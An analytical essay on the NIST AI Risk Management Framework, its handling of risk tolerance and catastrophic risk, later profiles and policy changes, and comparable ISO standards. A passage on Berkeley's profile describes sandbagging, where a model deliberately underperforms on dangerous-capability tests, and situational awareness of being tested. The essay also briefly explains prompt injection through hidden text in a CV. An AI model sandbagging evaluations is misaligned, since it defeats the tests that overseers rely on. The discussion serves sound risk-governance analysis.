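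Suppose two employers buy the same hiring tool, which wrongly rejects 3% of qualified applicants. One employer tolerates a rate of up to 5% and uses the tool, while the other tolerates only 1% and returns it. Both have followed the NIST framework, because each set a tolerance, wrote it down, measured the tool and acted on the result. An applicant who knows only that an employer uses the framework therefore can't tell how likely a wrongful rejection is.

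The difference between the employers may be reasonable. NIST recommends comparing an AI system with the people whose work it replaces or supports. If the first employer's recruiters used to reject 8% of qualified applicants, a tool that rejects 3% is a large improvement. But outsiders cannot use the framework to tell this employer from a careless one.

NIST asks organisations to show, before deployment, that a system's residual risk is within their tolerance. If the risk is too high, an organisation can improve the system or raise its tolerance. NIST also asks organisations to document their tolerances, so raising one would leave a record, but it doesn't ask them to publish that record.

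With a hiring tool, a lax employer mostly harms its own applicants. With a disaster that could reach everyone, one lax developer can undo the caution of all the others. Imagine ten developers, nine of which accept a 1 in 1,000,000 chance each year of causing a disaster, while the tenth accepts 1 in 1,000. If each runs as much risk as it accepts, and the risks are independent, then:

- combined yearly chance: about 1/1,000 + 9/1,000,000 = 0.001009, or 1 in 991
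- the same after the nine cautious developers become ten times stricter: about 1/1,000 + 9/10,000,000 = 0.0010009, or 1 in 999

Letting each organisation choose its own risk tolerance is much easier to defend for hiring errors than for catastrophes. With catastrophes, the least careful developer in effect chooses for everyone, and extra caution by nine other companies makes almost no difference.

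### Catastrophic risk from the concept paper to version 1.0

NIST's first words on catastrophic risk came almost verbatim from a public comment by the Future of Life Institute in 2021. The institute wrote that one of the greatest challenges was to evaluate effects that are long-term, systemic, improbable and large. It recommended looking at the subject through two "lenses", the aggregate risk from "low probability, high consequence effects" and alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend.

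NIST put both into the concept paper that December, with small changes. It replaced the institute's phrase "catastrophic or even existential risks" (existential risks threaten humanity's survival) with "costly outcomes or catastrophic risks". The institute had wanted alignment for "advanced or general" AI systems, and NIST kept only "advanced".

NIST also left out the institute's examples, which show that "aggregate" referred to rare harms that add up at scale rather than to a single great disaster. If a social media recommendation system radicalises 0.1% of its users, most people will never notice a problem, but on a service with 100 million users that is 100,000 people. In the other example, a rare fault in self-driving cars regularly causes accidents once enough of the cars are on the road.

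NIST dropped the passage from the first draft in March 2022. The Future of Life Institute asked NIST to restore the idea. Researchers at UC Berkeley, who had already named global catastrophic risks as a category in their 2021 comments, wanted a clearer discussion of systemic and catastrophic impacts. GovAI wanted more emphasis on unlikely but very large risks. A commenter who had written to NIST anonymously made a similar case publicly in the Foundation for American Innovation's *NIST's Artificial Intelligence Framework Should Address Low-Probability, High-Impact Risks* (2022). Most of these commenters came from organisations that already worked on extreme risks, so their agreement is weaker evidence of wide demand than the number of letters suggests.

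The second draft that August mentioned catastrophic risk again, in an instruction to stop work. NIST reworded that instruction for version 1.0. This table compares the three texts that mention catastrophic risk.

| | Concept paper (2021) | Second draft (2022) | Version 1.0 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | A challenge that calls for attention to aggregate risk and alignment | One of three signs that a system "presents the highest risk" | One of three examples of "unacceptable negative risk levels" |
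| Stopping work | A decision that an organisation might reach under Map | Development and deployment "should cease" in "some cases" | They "should cease", without the word "some" |
| When work may resume | Not stated | When risks "can be sufficiently mitigated" | When risks "can be sufficiently managed" |
| Alignment of advanced AI | "The need to ensure" it | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Where the passage appears | Overview | Risk tolerance | Risk prioritization |

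NIST also kept part of the concept paper's description of the problem. In the second draft and in version 1.0, NIST notes that AI risks differ in the same four dimensions (time scale, probability, reach and size of impact), but it no longer singles out the dangerous combination of them.

The most important cut was probably the sentence on alignment. The closest passages in version 1.0 are a remark that failures are harder to predict in large pre-trained models and a request for ways to switch off systems whose behaviour is inconsistent with their intended use. Both are useful, but a developer could act on both without investigating whether a model has learned the goal its designers intended.

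Some of the rewording made the instruction stronger. With the word "some" removed, it applies wherever a system's risk is unacceptable. NIST generally leaves organisations to decide what risk is acceptable, but it comes closest to prescribing a tolerance when it lists the presence of catastrophic risks as an example of unacceptable risk.

Changing "mitigated" to "managed" weakened the passage. Mitigating a risk means reducing it, but version 1.0 elsewhere lists accepting a risk and transferring it to someone else among the possible responses. A company could therefore argue that it had "managed" a catastrophic risk by deciding to live with it. NIST may only have wanted a word that matched the document's title, and critics could reply that such a risk was not "sufficiently" managed, but "mitigated" was still the safer choice.

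Neither version explains when a catastrophic risk is "present". NIST defines risk as a combination of probability and consequence, so even a one in a billion chance of a catastrophe is a catastrophic risk. Under that reading, developers would have to stop work on every frontier model. A developer could instead take "present" to mean likely or imminent, but then the instruction would rarely apply before it was too late. NIST doesn't provide the probability threshold needed to choose between these readings.

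### The case for covering catastrophic risk explicitly

In the concept paper, NIST had said that it wanted guidance that organisations could act on and would widely adopt. Four Berkeley researchers took this as a challenge. Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, drafted passages that NIST could insert into the framework as they stood. (All four also signed the Berkeley comments on the second draft, so the paper and the comments are really one voice.)

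They wanted organisations to look for possible misuses as well as intended uses, to assess effects on human rights, and to report what they found. Their central proposal concerned risk assessment. An organisation should not consider only the likeliest scenarios, and should not ignore a scenario because it can't yet measure the probability or the consequences. To rate impacts, they borrowed a five-level scale from a guide that NIST had published in 2012 for assessing risks to information systems. They added a list of factors that could lead to severe or catastrophic consequences for society:

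- the same failure occurring at once in several critical services, such as power and hospitals, because all of them rely on one model
- other effects that build up across society, such as the same bias in decisions about a large share of the population
- many high-impact uses or misuses beyond the one the developer intended, including a system's use in improving AI itself
- large harms from a badly specified goal, for example when a developer rewards a system for short-term results that are a poor stand-in for what people want

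Barrett and colleagues gave several reasons for including catastrophic risks. NIST's older guide already had a category for catastrophic effects, and NIST's cybersecurity framework refers readers to it. A risk that looks negligible over one year can become substantial over a longer period. For example, a 1% yearly chance of disaster adds up to almost 10% over ten years. They also argued that addressing catastrophic risk is compatible with fairness, because catastrophes often hurt disadvantaged people most.

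The proposal has a good answer to the obvious objection, that the extra tasks would cost too much. It divides AI systems into a few large general-purpose models, narrower products built on those models, and many small stand-alone systems. Only developers of the large models would face the full set of extra tasks, in a profile written for them. A small firm with a stand-alone tool would have nothing new to do. The examples of large models include BERT and GPT-3, which are primitive by today's standards, so a profile like this would need a definition that is updated as the technology changes.

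They also appealed to self-interest, arguing that a company that caused a disaster for society could face lawsuits and damage to its reputation and sales. This is true up to a point, but a company can't lose more than it has. If a company worth $10 billion runs a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $100 million a year, but the company's own expected loss is at most $1 million. A company that looked only at its own losses would spend about a hundredth of what the risk justifies.

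Read literally, the five-level scale also gives an accident that kills a handful of people the same top rating as a disaster that kills ten million. An event is rated "high" if it has a severe or catastrophic effect, such as a death, and "very high" if it has several. Barrett and colleagues allow organisations to use numerical estimates instead, which would fix this for any that can produce them.

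NIST accepted some of the Berkeley group's smaller suggestions. For instance, version 1.0 makes clear that an organisation should show a system to be safe before deploying it, where the second draft had referred to a "deployed product". It also suggests large language models as a possible subject for a profile. NIST left out the list of catastrophic factors and the rating scale. In a revision of their paper the month after version 1.0 appeared, Barrett and colleagues observed that NIST had so far treated catastrophic risks mostly as a challenge and given little detailed guidance on them.

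### The case for measurable, present harms

There are serious reasons to concentrate on harms that are already happening. An employer that finds its tool marking down foreign qualifications can change the tool and check a month later whether the change worked. Nobody gets that kind of feedback about a disaster that hasn't occurred. Money is also limited, and NIST warns that unrealistic expectations about risk can lead organisations to waste it. People whom AI systems already misjudge, like those the ACLU's comments were about, need help now.

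This is a good argument for starting with present harms, but not for leaving the others out. NIST points out that a risk an organisation can't measure properly isn't necessarily high or low. According to Barrett and colleagues, even the US Chamber of Commerce's technology centre asked NIST to address unmeasurable risks specifically and to suggest reasonable steps that wouldn't limit innovation.

Present harms can be hard to measure too. An employer can't count wrongful rejections because it never learns how the rejected applicants would have done in the job. It could have people review a sample of rejections, but the reviewers may share the tool's bias. NIST acknowledges that organisations can oversimplify or game their measurements, or miss differences between groups. Some of the harms that worried the Future of Life Institute, such as radicalisation by recommendation systems, would be easier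 to study than wrongful rejections because millions of people use the same product.

For risks that nobody can quantify, Barrett and colleagues proposed checking the developer's process. An auditor can verify that a developer looked for dangerous misuses, recorded them and assigned someone to each, but not that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster. This is better than ignoring such risks, though a company can also meet this kind of requirement with paperwork alone.

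The strongest objections came later and concerned the instruction to stop. NetChoice (2024), a trade association of internet companies, criticized a similar line in another NIST draft, which advised developers to stop if a model displayed "significant misuse risk". It argued that much of America's industry would never have developed if people had treated earlier inventions this way. The objection has some merit, since almost any useful technology carries some risk of misuse, and "significant" is as vague as "present". But the comparison works best for inventions whose failures were local, so that people could learn from one accident before the next, and is much weaker for failures too large to recover from, which the instruction in version 1.0 is meant to address.

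NetChoice also argued that only Congress, not NIST, has the authority to enact laws regulating the development of a new technology. Taken literally, this argument doesn't apply to NIST's guidance, which is voluntary and which developers may ignore. The argument is stronger where a state lets companies defend themselves in court by showing that they complied with the guidance, because a company that carried on despite a catastrophic risk might have to explain to a judge why it didn't stop.

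## How the NIST framework's scope has changed since 2023

NIST has not replaced version 1.0 of its framework, so the instruction to stop work when catastrophic risks are present still applies. Since 2023 the agency has extended the framework mainly through profiles. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to cut certain subjects from the framework.

NIST defines a profile as an implementation of the framework's functions, categories and subcategories for a particular setting, application or technology. The subcategories are short numbered outcomes. Govern 1.3, for example, is about deciding how much risk management a system needs, given the organisation's risk tolerance. A profile lists concrete actions under these outcomes. It can cover one sector, such as hiring, or something that many sectors share, such as large language models or cloud services. A profile is meant to start from the user's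 risk tolerance, so it doesn't normally supply the limit on acceptable risk that version 1.0 lacks.

### Twelve risks of generative AI

On 26 July 2024, NIST published its Generative AI Profile, which covers systems that produce text, images, audio or video. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had required it. President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025, but the profile remains available.

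NIST describes its twelve risks as unique to generative AI or exacerbated by it, but it rarely says which are which, so the last column of this table is mostly a judgement based on NIST's descriptions.

| Risk | What it covers | New or worse? |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or designs for such weapons | Worse: much of the knowledge was already public |
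| Confabulation | False content that a system presents with confidence | New: it follows from how generative models work |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Incitement, threats, encouragement of self-harm or crime | Worse: it takes less effort to produce |
| Data privacy | Leaks of personal information, or correct guesses at it | Mostly worse, though models that repeat memorised training data are a newer problem |
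| Environmental impacts | Energy use and emissions from training and running models | Worse: generating text takes more energy than sorting it |
| Harmful bias or homogenisation | Discrimination, uneven performance, outputs that are too alike | Bias is worse, and "model collapse" is new |
| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance, needless distrust, emotional attachment | Mostly worse: people already deferred too much to machines |
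| Information integrity | False or misleading content on a large scale | Worse: it is cheaper to make and easier to target |
| Information security | Easier hacking, and attacks on the AI system itself | Hacking is worse, and prompt injection is new |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works, exposure of trade secrets | Mostly worse, with memorised training data as a new route |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Synthetic child abuse material, intimate images of adults without their consent | Worse: anyone can now make realistic images |
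| Value chain and component integration | Data, models and software from suppliers that nobody has properly checked | Worse, as NIST states outright |

Confabulation is the only one of the twelve risks that is entirely new. It happens because a language model predicts likely text, which is sometimes false. Some of the other risks have new parts, including model collapse and prompt injection. Model collapse can happen when developers train a model too heavily on the output of other models, and unusual cases disappear from its output. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that the system will read. For example, a job applicant might hide text in a CV to fool a hiring tool.

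The profile fills a gap in version 1.0, where NIST wrote mostly about the characteristics of a good system and little about particular dangers. A footnote also sorts risks into malfunctions, misuse by people and harms to society at large, which the earlier figure of harms did not. The sorting is rough. Data privacy appears in all three groups, and NIST puts human-AI configuration under misuse, although a recruiter who trusts a ranking too much isn't misusing anything on purpose.

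### From a description to an action

The CBRN entry shows how NIST gets from a danger to a list of tasks. Its description is cautious. A language model might help someone without scientific training to find and combine public information about weapons. The studies NIST cited found that models gave minimal help beyond a search engine, and making a weapon still took expertise, materials and equipment. NIST added that specialised tools trained on biological and chemical data might help more with design than a chatbot could. (The studies tested models that are now several generations old.)

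NIST then links the risk to actions throughout the framework. Under Govern, it suggests that an organisation:

- write a test plan and response policy before developing a highly capable model, then test it periodically for dangerous capabilities
- set minimum thresholds that a system must meet before anyone approves its deployment
- ask stakeholder communities which uses are unacceptable
- plan how to halt development or deployment if the risk is unacceptable
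- involve national security professionals
- protect whistleblowers who report a well-substantiated danger to public safety

A developer can act on this much more easily than on the word "safe", but NIST doesn't specify which test result should stop a release. Suppose testers give 50 novices a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, and 3 of the 25 who use the model succeed, compared with 2 of the 25 who use a search engine. That one-person difference could easily be chance, and a developer could cite the profile to justify either releasing the model or holding it back.

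NIST has begun to work on the measurement problem. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), dated 24 November, invites comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about how to evaluate "uplift", the extra ability that a model gives its user. ("SI" is the federal government's new abbreviation for AI.) With better measurements, the developer could judge whether the one extra success is meaningful, but somebody would still have to decide how much uplift is too much.

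The profile also treats very large risks a little differently from version 1.0. Version 1.0 gives the case where catastrophic risks are "present" as one example of an unacceptable risk, and says that work "should cease". The parallel example in the profile is that "large-scale risks could occur". This favours the more cautious reading of the vague word "present", but NIST asks for a weaker response, with organisations only needing to re-evaluate their risk tolerances and have a plan for halting.

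NIST limited the profile to risks for which evidence already existed, and left out speculative ones that might arise in more advanced systems. It didn't apply this rule very strictly, since the description of weapons risk begins with "In the future" and NIST accepted that some of the capabilities were beyond existing tools. Yet none of the twelve entries deals with a model that has learned the wrong goal, a subject NIST dropped after its 2021 concept paper. In the invented case of a frontier model that might harm ten million people, the profile is useful if the danger is a terrorist with a chatbot, but much less useful if it is the model's own behaviour.

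### Who has to do all this

*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* puts the number of suggested actions at more than 200. NIST warns that actions for developers may not be relevant to deployers, but it lists the relevant actors for each subcategory rather than for each action, so users have to work out which actions apply to them. A large developer can assign a team to this, but a ten-person firm that buys a hiring tool probably can't. Most of the actions on weapons would be irrelevant to such a firm.

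Some of the supplier actions do suit such a firm. NIST suggests contracts that set quality and security requirements, and clauses that let a customer evaluate a supplier's processes. In the hiring case, the employer could use such a clause to find out how the vendor had tested the frontier model its tool is built on. This partly answers the complaint that version 1.0 does not mark the boundaries between companies, but only if the employer has enough bargaining power to get the clause.

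The profile also covers "algorithmic monoculture", NIST's term for many organisations relying on the same model, so that their errors coincide. An applicant marked down for a career gap by one employer's tool can try elsewhere, but if fifty employers use tools built on the same model, all fifty may reject her for the same reason. No single employer can detect this harm, because its records contain only its own rejection.

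The working group concentrated on governance, tracing where content comes from, testing before deployment, and disclosing incidents. The actions mostly follow those subjects, which is why so many concern the origin of content. NIST said it might add other subjects later.

### A narrower profile for critical infrastructure

The next profile has a much more definite reader. Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Concept Note*, dated 7 April, announced that NIST would write one for operators of critical infrastructure. ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) gives energy, water and transportation as examples. (ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, coordinates voluntary standards in the United States.)

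These operators are mostly deployers. The planned profile would first guide them to suitable risk management practices, then help them explain their requirements to developers and others in the supply chain. Deployers would therefore write the specification that developers have to meet.

Suppose a water utility wants an AI system to adjust the dose of chlorine. The utility could set three requirements from the concept note. The first is deterministic behaviour, meaning that the same sensor readings always produce the same dose. The second is graceful degradation, so that a broken sensor makes the system less precise instead of useless. The third is a fail-safe, such as a fixed dosing rule that takes over when readings leave the range in which testers have verified the system.

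Generative models fit these requirements badly because they often give different answers to the same question and, according to NIST's earlier profile, confabulate as a natural result of their design. An operator following the requirements might let a language model summarise maintenance records but not control valves. Sheh and Stanley's examples include some systems that would be easier to trust with control, such as models that incorporate the laws of physics and have verifiable performance guarantees. Their examples also include AI agents that respond to cyber attacks on their own, within tested limits.

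The note discusses desirable features more than harms. None of its eight examples concerns bias, for instance, although Sheh and Stanley say that the profile will address the trustworthiness characteristics of version 1.0, which include fairness. They promise "measurable steps" but no acceptable failure rate. NIST could perhaps defend such a rate for infrastructure, because engineers there already work with such rates, but a single figure for both water treatment and railways would be hard to choose.

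The stated purpose has shifted too. Biden's order called for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. Sheh and Stanley want to give operators more confidence to deploy AI agents and tools, and vendors more certainty. Strict guidance can serve both safety and adoption, and the note's technical requirements are strict. But operators may also need a profile to help them recognize when they shouldn't deploy a system at all, and the note has little on that.

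On 5 December 2026, NIST's list of AI news contained no draft of the infrastructure profile. NIST is separately drafting a Cyber AI Profile as a companion to its Cybersecurity Framework.

### Berkeley's profiles for developers and for agents

Anyone can write a profile, and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote one for developers of large models after urging NIST in 2022 to give those developers extra tasks. They later revised it to focus more on the companies that build general-purpose models and less on the products that other firms make from them.

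The audience is therefore narrower than that of NIST's Generative AI Profile, and the list of dangers is more extensive. In the revision, the Berkeley group said more about manipulation and deception by models, and about "situational awareness", a model's ability to work out facts about its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested. It also covered "sandbagging", in which a model performs below its real ability during a test for dangerous capabilities.

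Sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on a test on purpose, matters a great deal for NIST's approach to weapons risk because nearly everything in that approach starts from a test. A developer could write the test plan, set the threshold and hire independent evaluators, and still release a dangerous model that had sandbagged. The Berkeley group placed the problem under Map, where organisations record possible impacts, and under Govern, where they assign responsibilities. That order of work seems right, because someone has to be responsible for asking whether a low score is genuine before anyone relies on it.

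Other additions cover auditing training data and protecting model weights, the numbers needed to run a model, from theft. The group also copied actions from NIST's Generative AI Profile into the Berkeley profile, so developers can use the latter without giving up NIST's work.

Berkeley has a separate profile for AI agents, which carry out tasks by using tools such as a web browser or an email account. There is a good case for one, because a recruiter can read and discard an unfair rejection letter drafted by a chatbot, but an agent may have already sent it. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* finds a widening gap between agentic AI and the three main instruments it compares, including the NIST framework.

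Outside organisations can produce profiles faster than NIST and include dangers that a consensus document would leave out, but their profiles lack NIST's authority. Government purchasers who expect suppliers to follow NIST may not accept a university's profile instead, and a company in Texas that relied on one in court would first have to persuade a judge that it counted as a recognised framework.

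### The White House instruction

On 23 July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which recommends that the Department of Commerce, through NIST, revise the framework to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change" (text reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *2025 AI Action Plan*).

The administration gave freedom of speech as its reason. The plan predicts that AI will play a profound role in education, work and the media, and argues that government policy must not interfere with free expression. It also says the AI that the government buys should reflect truth "rather than social engineering agendas". According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *America's AI action plan aims to gut regulation and expand manufacturing* (2025), the plan treats ideological bias as an obstacle to AI progress.

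The free-speech argument has some force on misinformation. The information integrity category in NIST's Generative AI Profile includes content that "may not distinguish fact from opinion or fiction or acknowledge uncertainties". That description would cover many newspaper columns and most satire. A company that wanted to please a government customer could follow such guidance by making its model refuse lawful political arguments, even if nobody had ordered it to.

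That argument is much weaker for the other two subjects. Measuring how much electricity a model uses doesn't restrict anyone's speech, and neither does checking whether a hiring tool marks down foreign qualifications. An administration could have other reasons for dropping these subjects, such as cost or a belief that they don't belong in a technical framework, but it would have to defend those reasons separately.

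Critics made two complaints. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, observed that the framework doesn't specifically mention misinformation or disinformation, so there are no such references to eliminate. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) objected to removing the references to diversity, equity and inclusion, arguing that bias in AI systems is proven, and worried about what NIST will stop covering. Whether that worry is justified depends on how NIST carries out the instruction.

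### Changing the words or changing the risks

This table assesses, for each subject, whether an organisation that follows the revised text would still look for the same harms. The White House named only the framework, so NIST could leave the Generative AI Profile unchanged, but the profile contains much of the material on these subjects.

| | Misinformation | Diversity, equity and inclusion | Climate change |
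|---|---|---|---|
| Passages in version 1.0 | No specific mention | Experts in the field among those who do design work; the heading of Govern 3, on the workforce; remarks on "inequitable" outcomes | Remarks on the planet and sustainability; an entry under Measure for environmental impact |
| Passages in the Generative AI Profile | The information integrity risk and its actions | The bias and homogenisation risk; advice to use teams of "diverse composition" after incidents | The environmental risk, including carbon emissions from training |
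| A change of words | Write "false or misleading content" | Drop the named experts and the heading, and keep harmful bias | Drop "sustainability", and keep the entry on environmental impact |
| A change in the risks covered | Delete information integrity | Delete fairness or the tests for it | Delete the environmental entries |

Read literally, the instruction is narrow. NIST could remove the named experts, rewrite the heading of Govern 3 and change some adjectives, and an employer would still have to check its hiring tool for harmful bias. FAS's objection would then mostly miss. On a broad reading, NIST would remove fairness as a characteristic of trustworthy AI, and an employer could follow the framework in full without ever comparing rejection rates between groups. (US law would still forbid it to discriminate.)

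Some changes could narrow the framework's scope without altering its text on risk. Govern 3 is partly about who takes part in decisions on risk. If NIST deletes it, the list of harms stays the same, but a team whose members have similar backgrounds may not think of some of them. For example, a recruiter who has never had a career gap might not consider how a hiring tool scores applicants who have. Organisations seldom test for a harm that nobody recorded at the start.

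Deleting the information integrity category would also have a limited effect, because other categories cover some of the same risks. Confabulation covers a chatbot that invents a patient's medical history, and information security covers a criminal who uses a model to write phishing emails. The deletion would mainly remove coverage of deliberate propaganda and forged images of public events, such as NIST's example of a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon that briefly moved the stock market.

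Some signs suggest that NIST has not dropped bias as a concern. The consortium of outside organisations that it reorganised in May 2026 has a task group on bias and other limitations of generative AI. The April concept note also refers readers to the existing characteristics without removing fairness. Neither commits NIST to keeping fairness in the revised framework.

### No revised version yet

By 5 December 2026, more than sixteen months after the Action Plan, NIST had not published a revised framework. NIST said on its main framework page in June that a revision was under way, and in August it still described the new version as "in progress" in its resource centre. Its list of AI news on 5 December did not include a revised framework.

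Some web pages announce an "AI RMF 2.0", but the claim is reliable only if NIST confirms it on its own site. It is easy to confuse this name with the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a different NIST document that does appear in the agency's recent news.

The reason for the delay is unclear. Deleting a few words would not take sixteen months, so NIST may be planning a larger revision, perhaps to deal with agents or general-purpose models, or it may have given the work a low priority. On the page where it cites the Action Plan's instruction, NIST also calls the framework a "living document" that it will review regularly, so the changes could go well beyond those the White House asked for.

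### New names for the institute and the consortium

Version 1.0 stayed the same, but in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute, the NIST body that tests advanced models, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) described the new centre as industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research on commercial AI. FedScoop, a government technology news outlet, saw a move away from "safety" towards rapid development, but judged that the centre's main role was more or less the same, since it would still evaluate models' capabilities and vulnerabilities.

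In May 2026, NIST then renamed the institute's consortium, changing it from the AI Safety Institute Consortium to the NIST AI Consortium. NIST attributes the change to a recommendation in the Action Plan. It had set up the consortium in 2024 so that companies, universities and other organisations could advise on measuring AI safety, and membership had grown from about 200 to about 280. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the agency had published no records of the consortium's meetings, goals or achievements, so outsiders can't easily tell how much the renaming changes.

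ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) lists the consortium's new emphases as measurement, innovation and adoption, including the promotion of American AI technology. One of the six task groups works on chemical and biological security, so the consortium still covers severe risks even though its name no longer includes "safety". NIST admits qualified organisations in the order they apply, which is simple and hard to manipulate but does not ensure that affected people are represented.

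### From "artificial intelligence" to "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). Technology executives signed a separate accord the same day, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026).

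Trump had argued at the United Nations a week earlier that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump then held a vote on his social media account, where 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" and the rest to "superior intelligence". The White House also argued that the old name implies that the tools merely copy human thinking.

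The legal definition of AI has not changed. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that SI covers whatever the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act already defines as AI, which is a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. Existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording. Only Congress can amend the statute, but Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a definition of SI for Congress, including any change to the statutory definition of AI. The deadline fell on 28 November, and it is unclear whether Kratsios met it.

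NIST adopted the new term quickly. The day after the order, it updated *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page on its work in the field. The page still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework" under that name. The contact for questions is still the NIST "AI RMF Team". CAISI, the former safety institute, now appears in NIST's news as "CAISSI".

New documents do use the term. On 9 November NIST (2026) released a draft "SI Report" on attacks against AI systems and ways to counter them. It is intended for people responsible for designing, developing, deploying, evaluating and governing SI systems, who are almost exactly the primary audiences that NIST proposed in its 2021 concept paper.

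The federal use of "super intelligence" may still confuse readers because, as Croxton (2026) points out in *'Super Intelligence'*, the phrase already had a technical meaning. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people across nearly all intellectual work, while the federal usage also covers a tool that ranks CVs. A reader who sees "SI risk" in a government document can't tell whether it refers to unfair rejections or to a machine that nobody can control, the two kinds of risk that a framework most needs to keep apart.

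Organisations outside the federal government have a more practical problem with terminology. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* describes the challenge for companies' governance programmes, and Wiley Rein warns that federal documents may diverge from state laws and international standards that still refer to AI. A multinational company could need two glossaries for the same software, one for a federal contract and another for its ISO certificate.

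State laws could make the difference matter in court. The Texas defence refers to the most recent version of NIST's profile for generative artificial intelligence. If NIST reissues the profile with "Super Intelligence" in its title, a judge would probably accept it as the same document, but a company accused of a violation would bear the legal costs of settling the question.

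## ISO's standards for risk in general and for AI

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a federation of national standards bodies. Its standard for risk of any kind is ISO 31000 (2018). NIST took part of its definition of risk from that standard. ISO later wrote two standards for AI with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its counterpart for electrical technology. ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) gives guidance on AI risk, and ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for managing AI across an organisation.

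| | ISO 31000 | ISO/IEC 23894 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Anyone who manages risk in any organisation | Organisations that develop, produce, deploy or use AI | Organisations that provide or use products or services with AI in them |
| Scope | Every type of risk, in every activity | Risk specifically related to AI | The policies and processes behind an organisation's AI work |
| What following it involves | Repeating a cycle of steps | The same cycle, with extra advice on AI | Meeting requirements on policy, roles, risk, effects on people, and audits |
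| Typical verb | "should" | "should" | "shall" |
| Certification | No | No | Yes |

### The ISO 31000 process

The 16 pages of ISO's *Risk management* (2018) address people who "create and protect value in organizations". An employer that applied the process to its hiring tool would go through these steps:

1. **Scope, context and criteria.** The employer decides what it is examining, such as the tool's use in one country. It also decides how much risk it will take in pursuit of its objectives, which might be to fill posts quickly and stay within discrimination law.
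2. **Identification.** It lists what could help or hinder those objectives. Rejected applicants might sue, but the tool might also find good candidates whom recruiters miss.
3. **Analysis.** It estimates likelihoods and consequences, checks how well existing safeguards work, and notes how confident it is.
4. **Evaluation.** It compares the results with its criteria. It may then do nothing, look for a remedy, study the risk further or reconsider its objectives.
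5. **Treatment.** It can stop using the tool, remove the cause of the problem, or reduce the likelihood or the consequences. It can also share the risk through a contract or insurance, accept it knowingly, or take more risk to pursue an opportunity. If the remaining risk is still unacceptable, it tries again.

At every step the employer also consults stakeholders, monitors the results and keeps records.

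The outcome depends mostly on the criteria. ISO recommends that they reflect the organisation's values, objectives and resources, and that the organisation consider its obligations and the views of stakeholders. An employer may therefore take rejected applicants' views into account, but it sets the limit on risk itself, as it does under the NIST framework.

ISO concedes that highly uncertain events are difficult to quantify, which matters most when the consequences are severe. It advises combining several techniques. This is sensible, but it wouldn't settle the earlier dispute over whether a disaster has a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, because a panel of experts and a scenario exercise would both rely on guesses.

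ISO confirmed the standard in 2023 and now lists it for revision.

### What the two AI standards add

ISO/IEC 23894 is hard to use without a copy of ISO 31000, because many of its clauses consist of one sentence stating that the corresponding guidance in ISO 31000 applies. Its table of eight principles offers nothing specific to AI for three of them. CEN and CENELEC, Europe's main standards bodies, reproduce the international text unchanged in the European edition, *Information technology* (2024).

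The standard does add useful advice. An organisation should keep an inventory of where it develops or uses AI. It should expect risks to change, since some systems keep learning after release, and can compare a new system with the one being replaced. The organisation should also expect AI to affect more people than it first foresaw. With the hiring tool, these might include people who hear about the tool and never apply.

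ISO/IEC 42001 is much more demanding. To meet the requirements in ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), the employer would have to:

- work out its role (the employer is a user of AI, and the applicants are "AI subjects")
- fix the boundaries of its management system
- have its top management adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities
- set criteria for acceptable risk, then assess risks to itself, to individuals and to society
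- choose its safeguards, compare them with a reference list, and justify each one that it includes or leaves out
- have managers approve the plan and accept the residual risk
- assess the system's effects on people and society
- audit itself, review the results and correct failures

The reference list contains 38 controls, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*. ISO and IEC consider the standard suitable for organisations of any size, but a ten-person firm would probably need a consultant to implement it.

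### Risk to objectives and risk of harm

ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", where the objectives are the organisation's own. An effect is a deviation from what the organisation expected, and it can be positive, negative or both. ISO also defines a consequence as an outcome "affecting objectives", so on a strict reading an injury to a stranger isn't a consequence unless it affects the organisation's objectives.

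ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51, is for committees that draft standards with safety content. It defines risk as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm". Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, regardless of whose objectives suffer. A risk is tolerable if people accept it in a given context "based on the current values of society".

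The difference is easiest to see in an invented case. A company runs a navigation app, and its AI system learns to send drivers through residential streets at rush hour. Journeys get shorter, but these streets have few crossings and many children. Guide 51 breaks the probability of harm into three parts, which here give:

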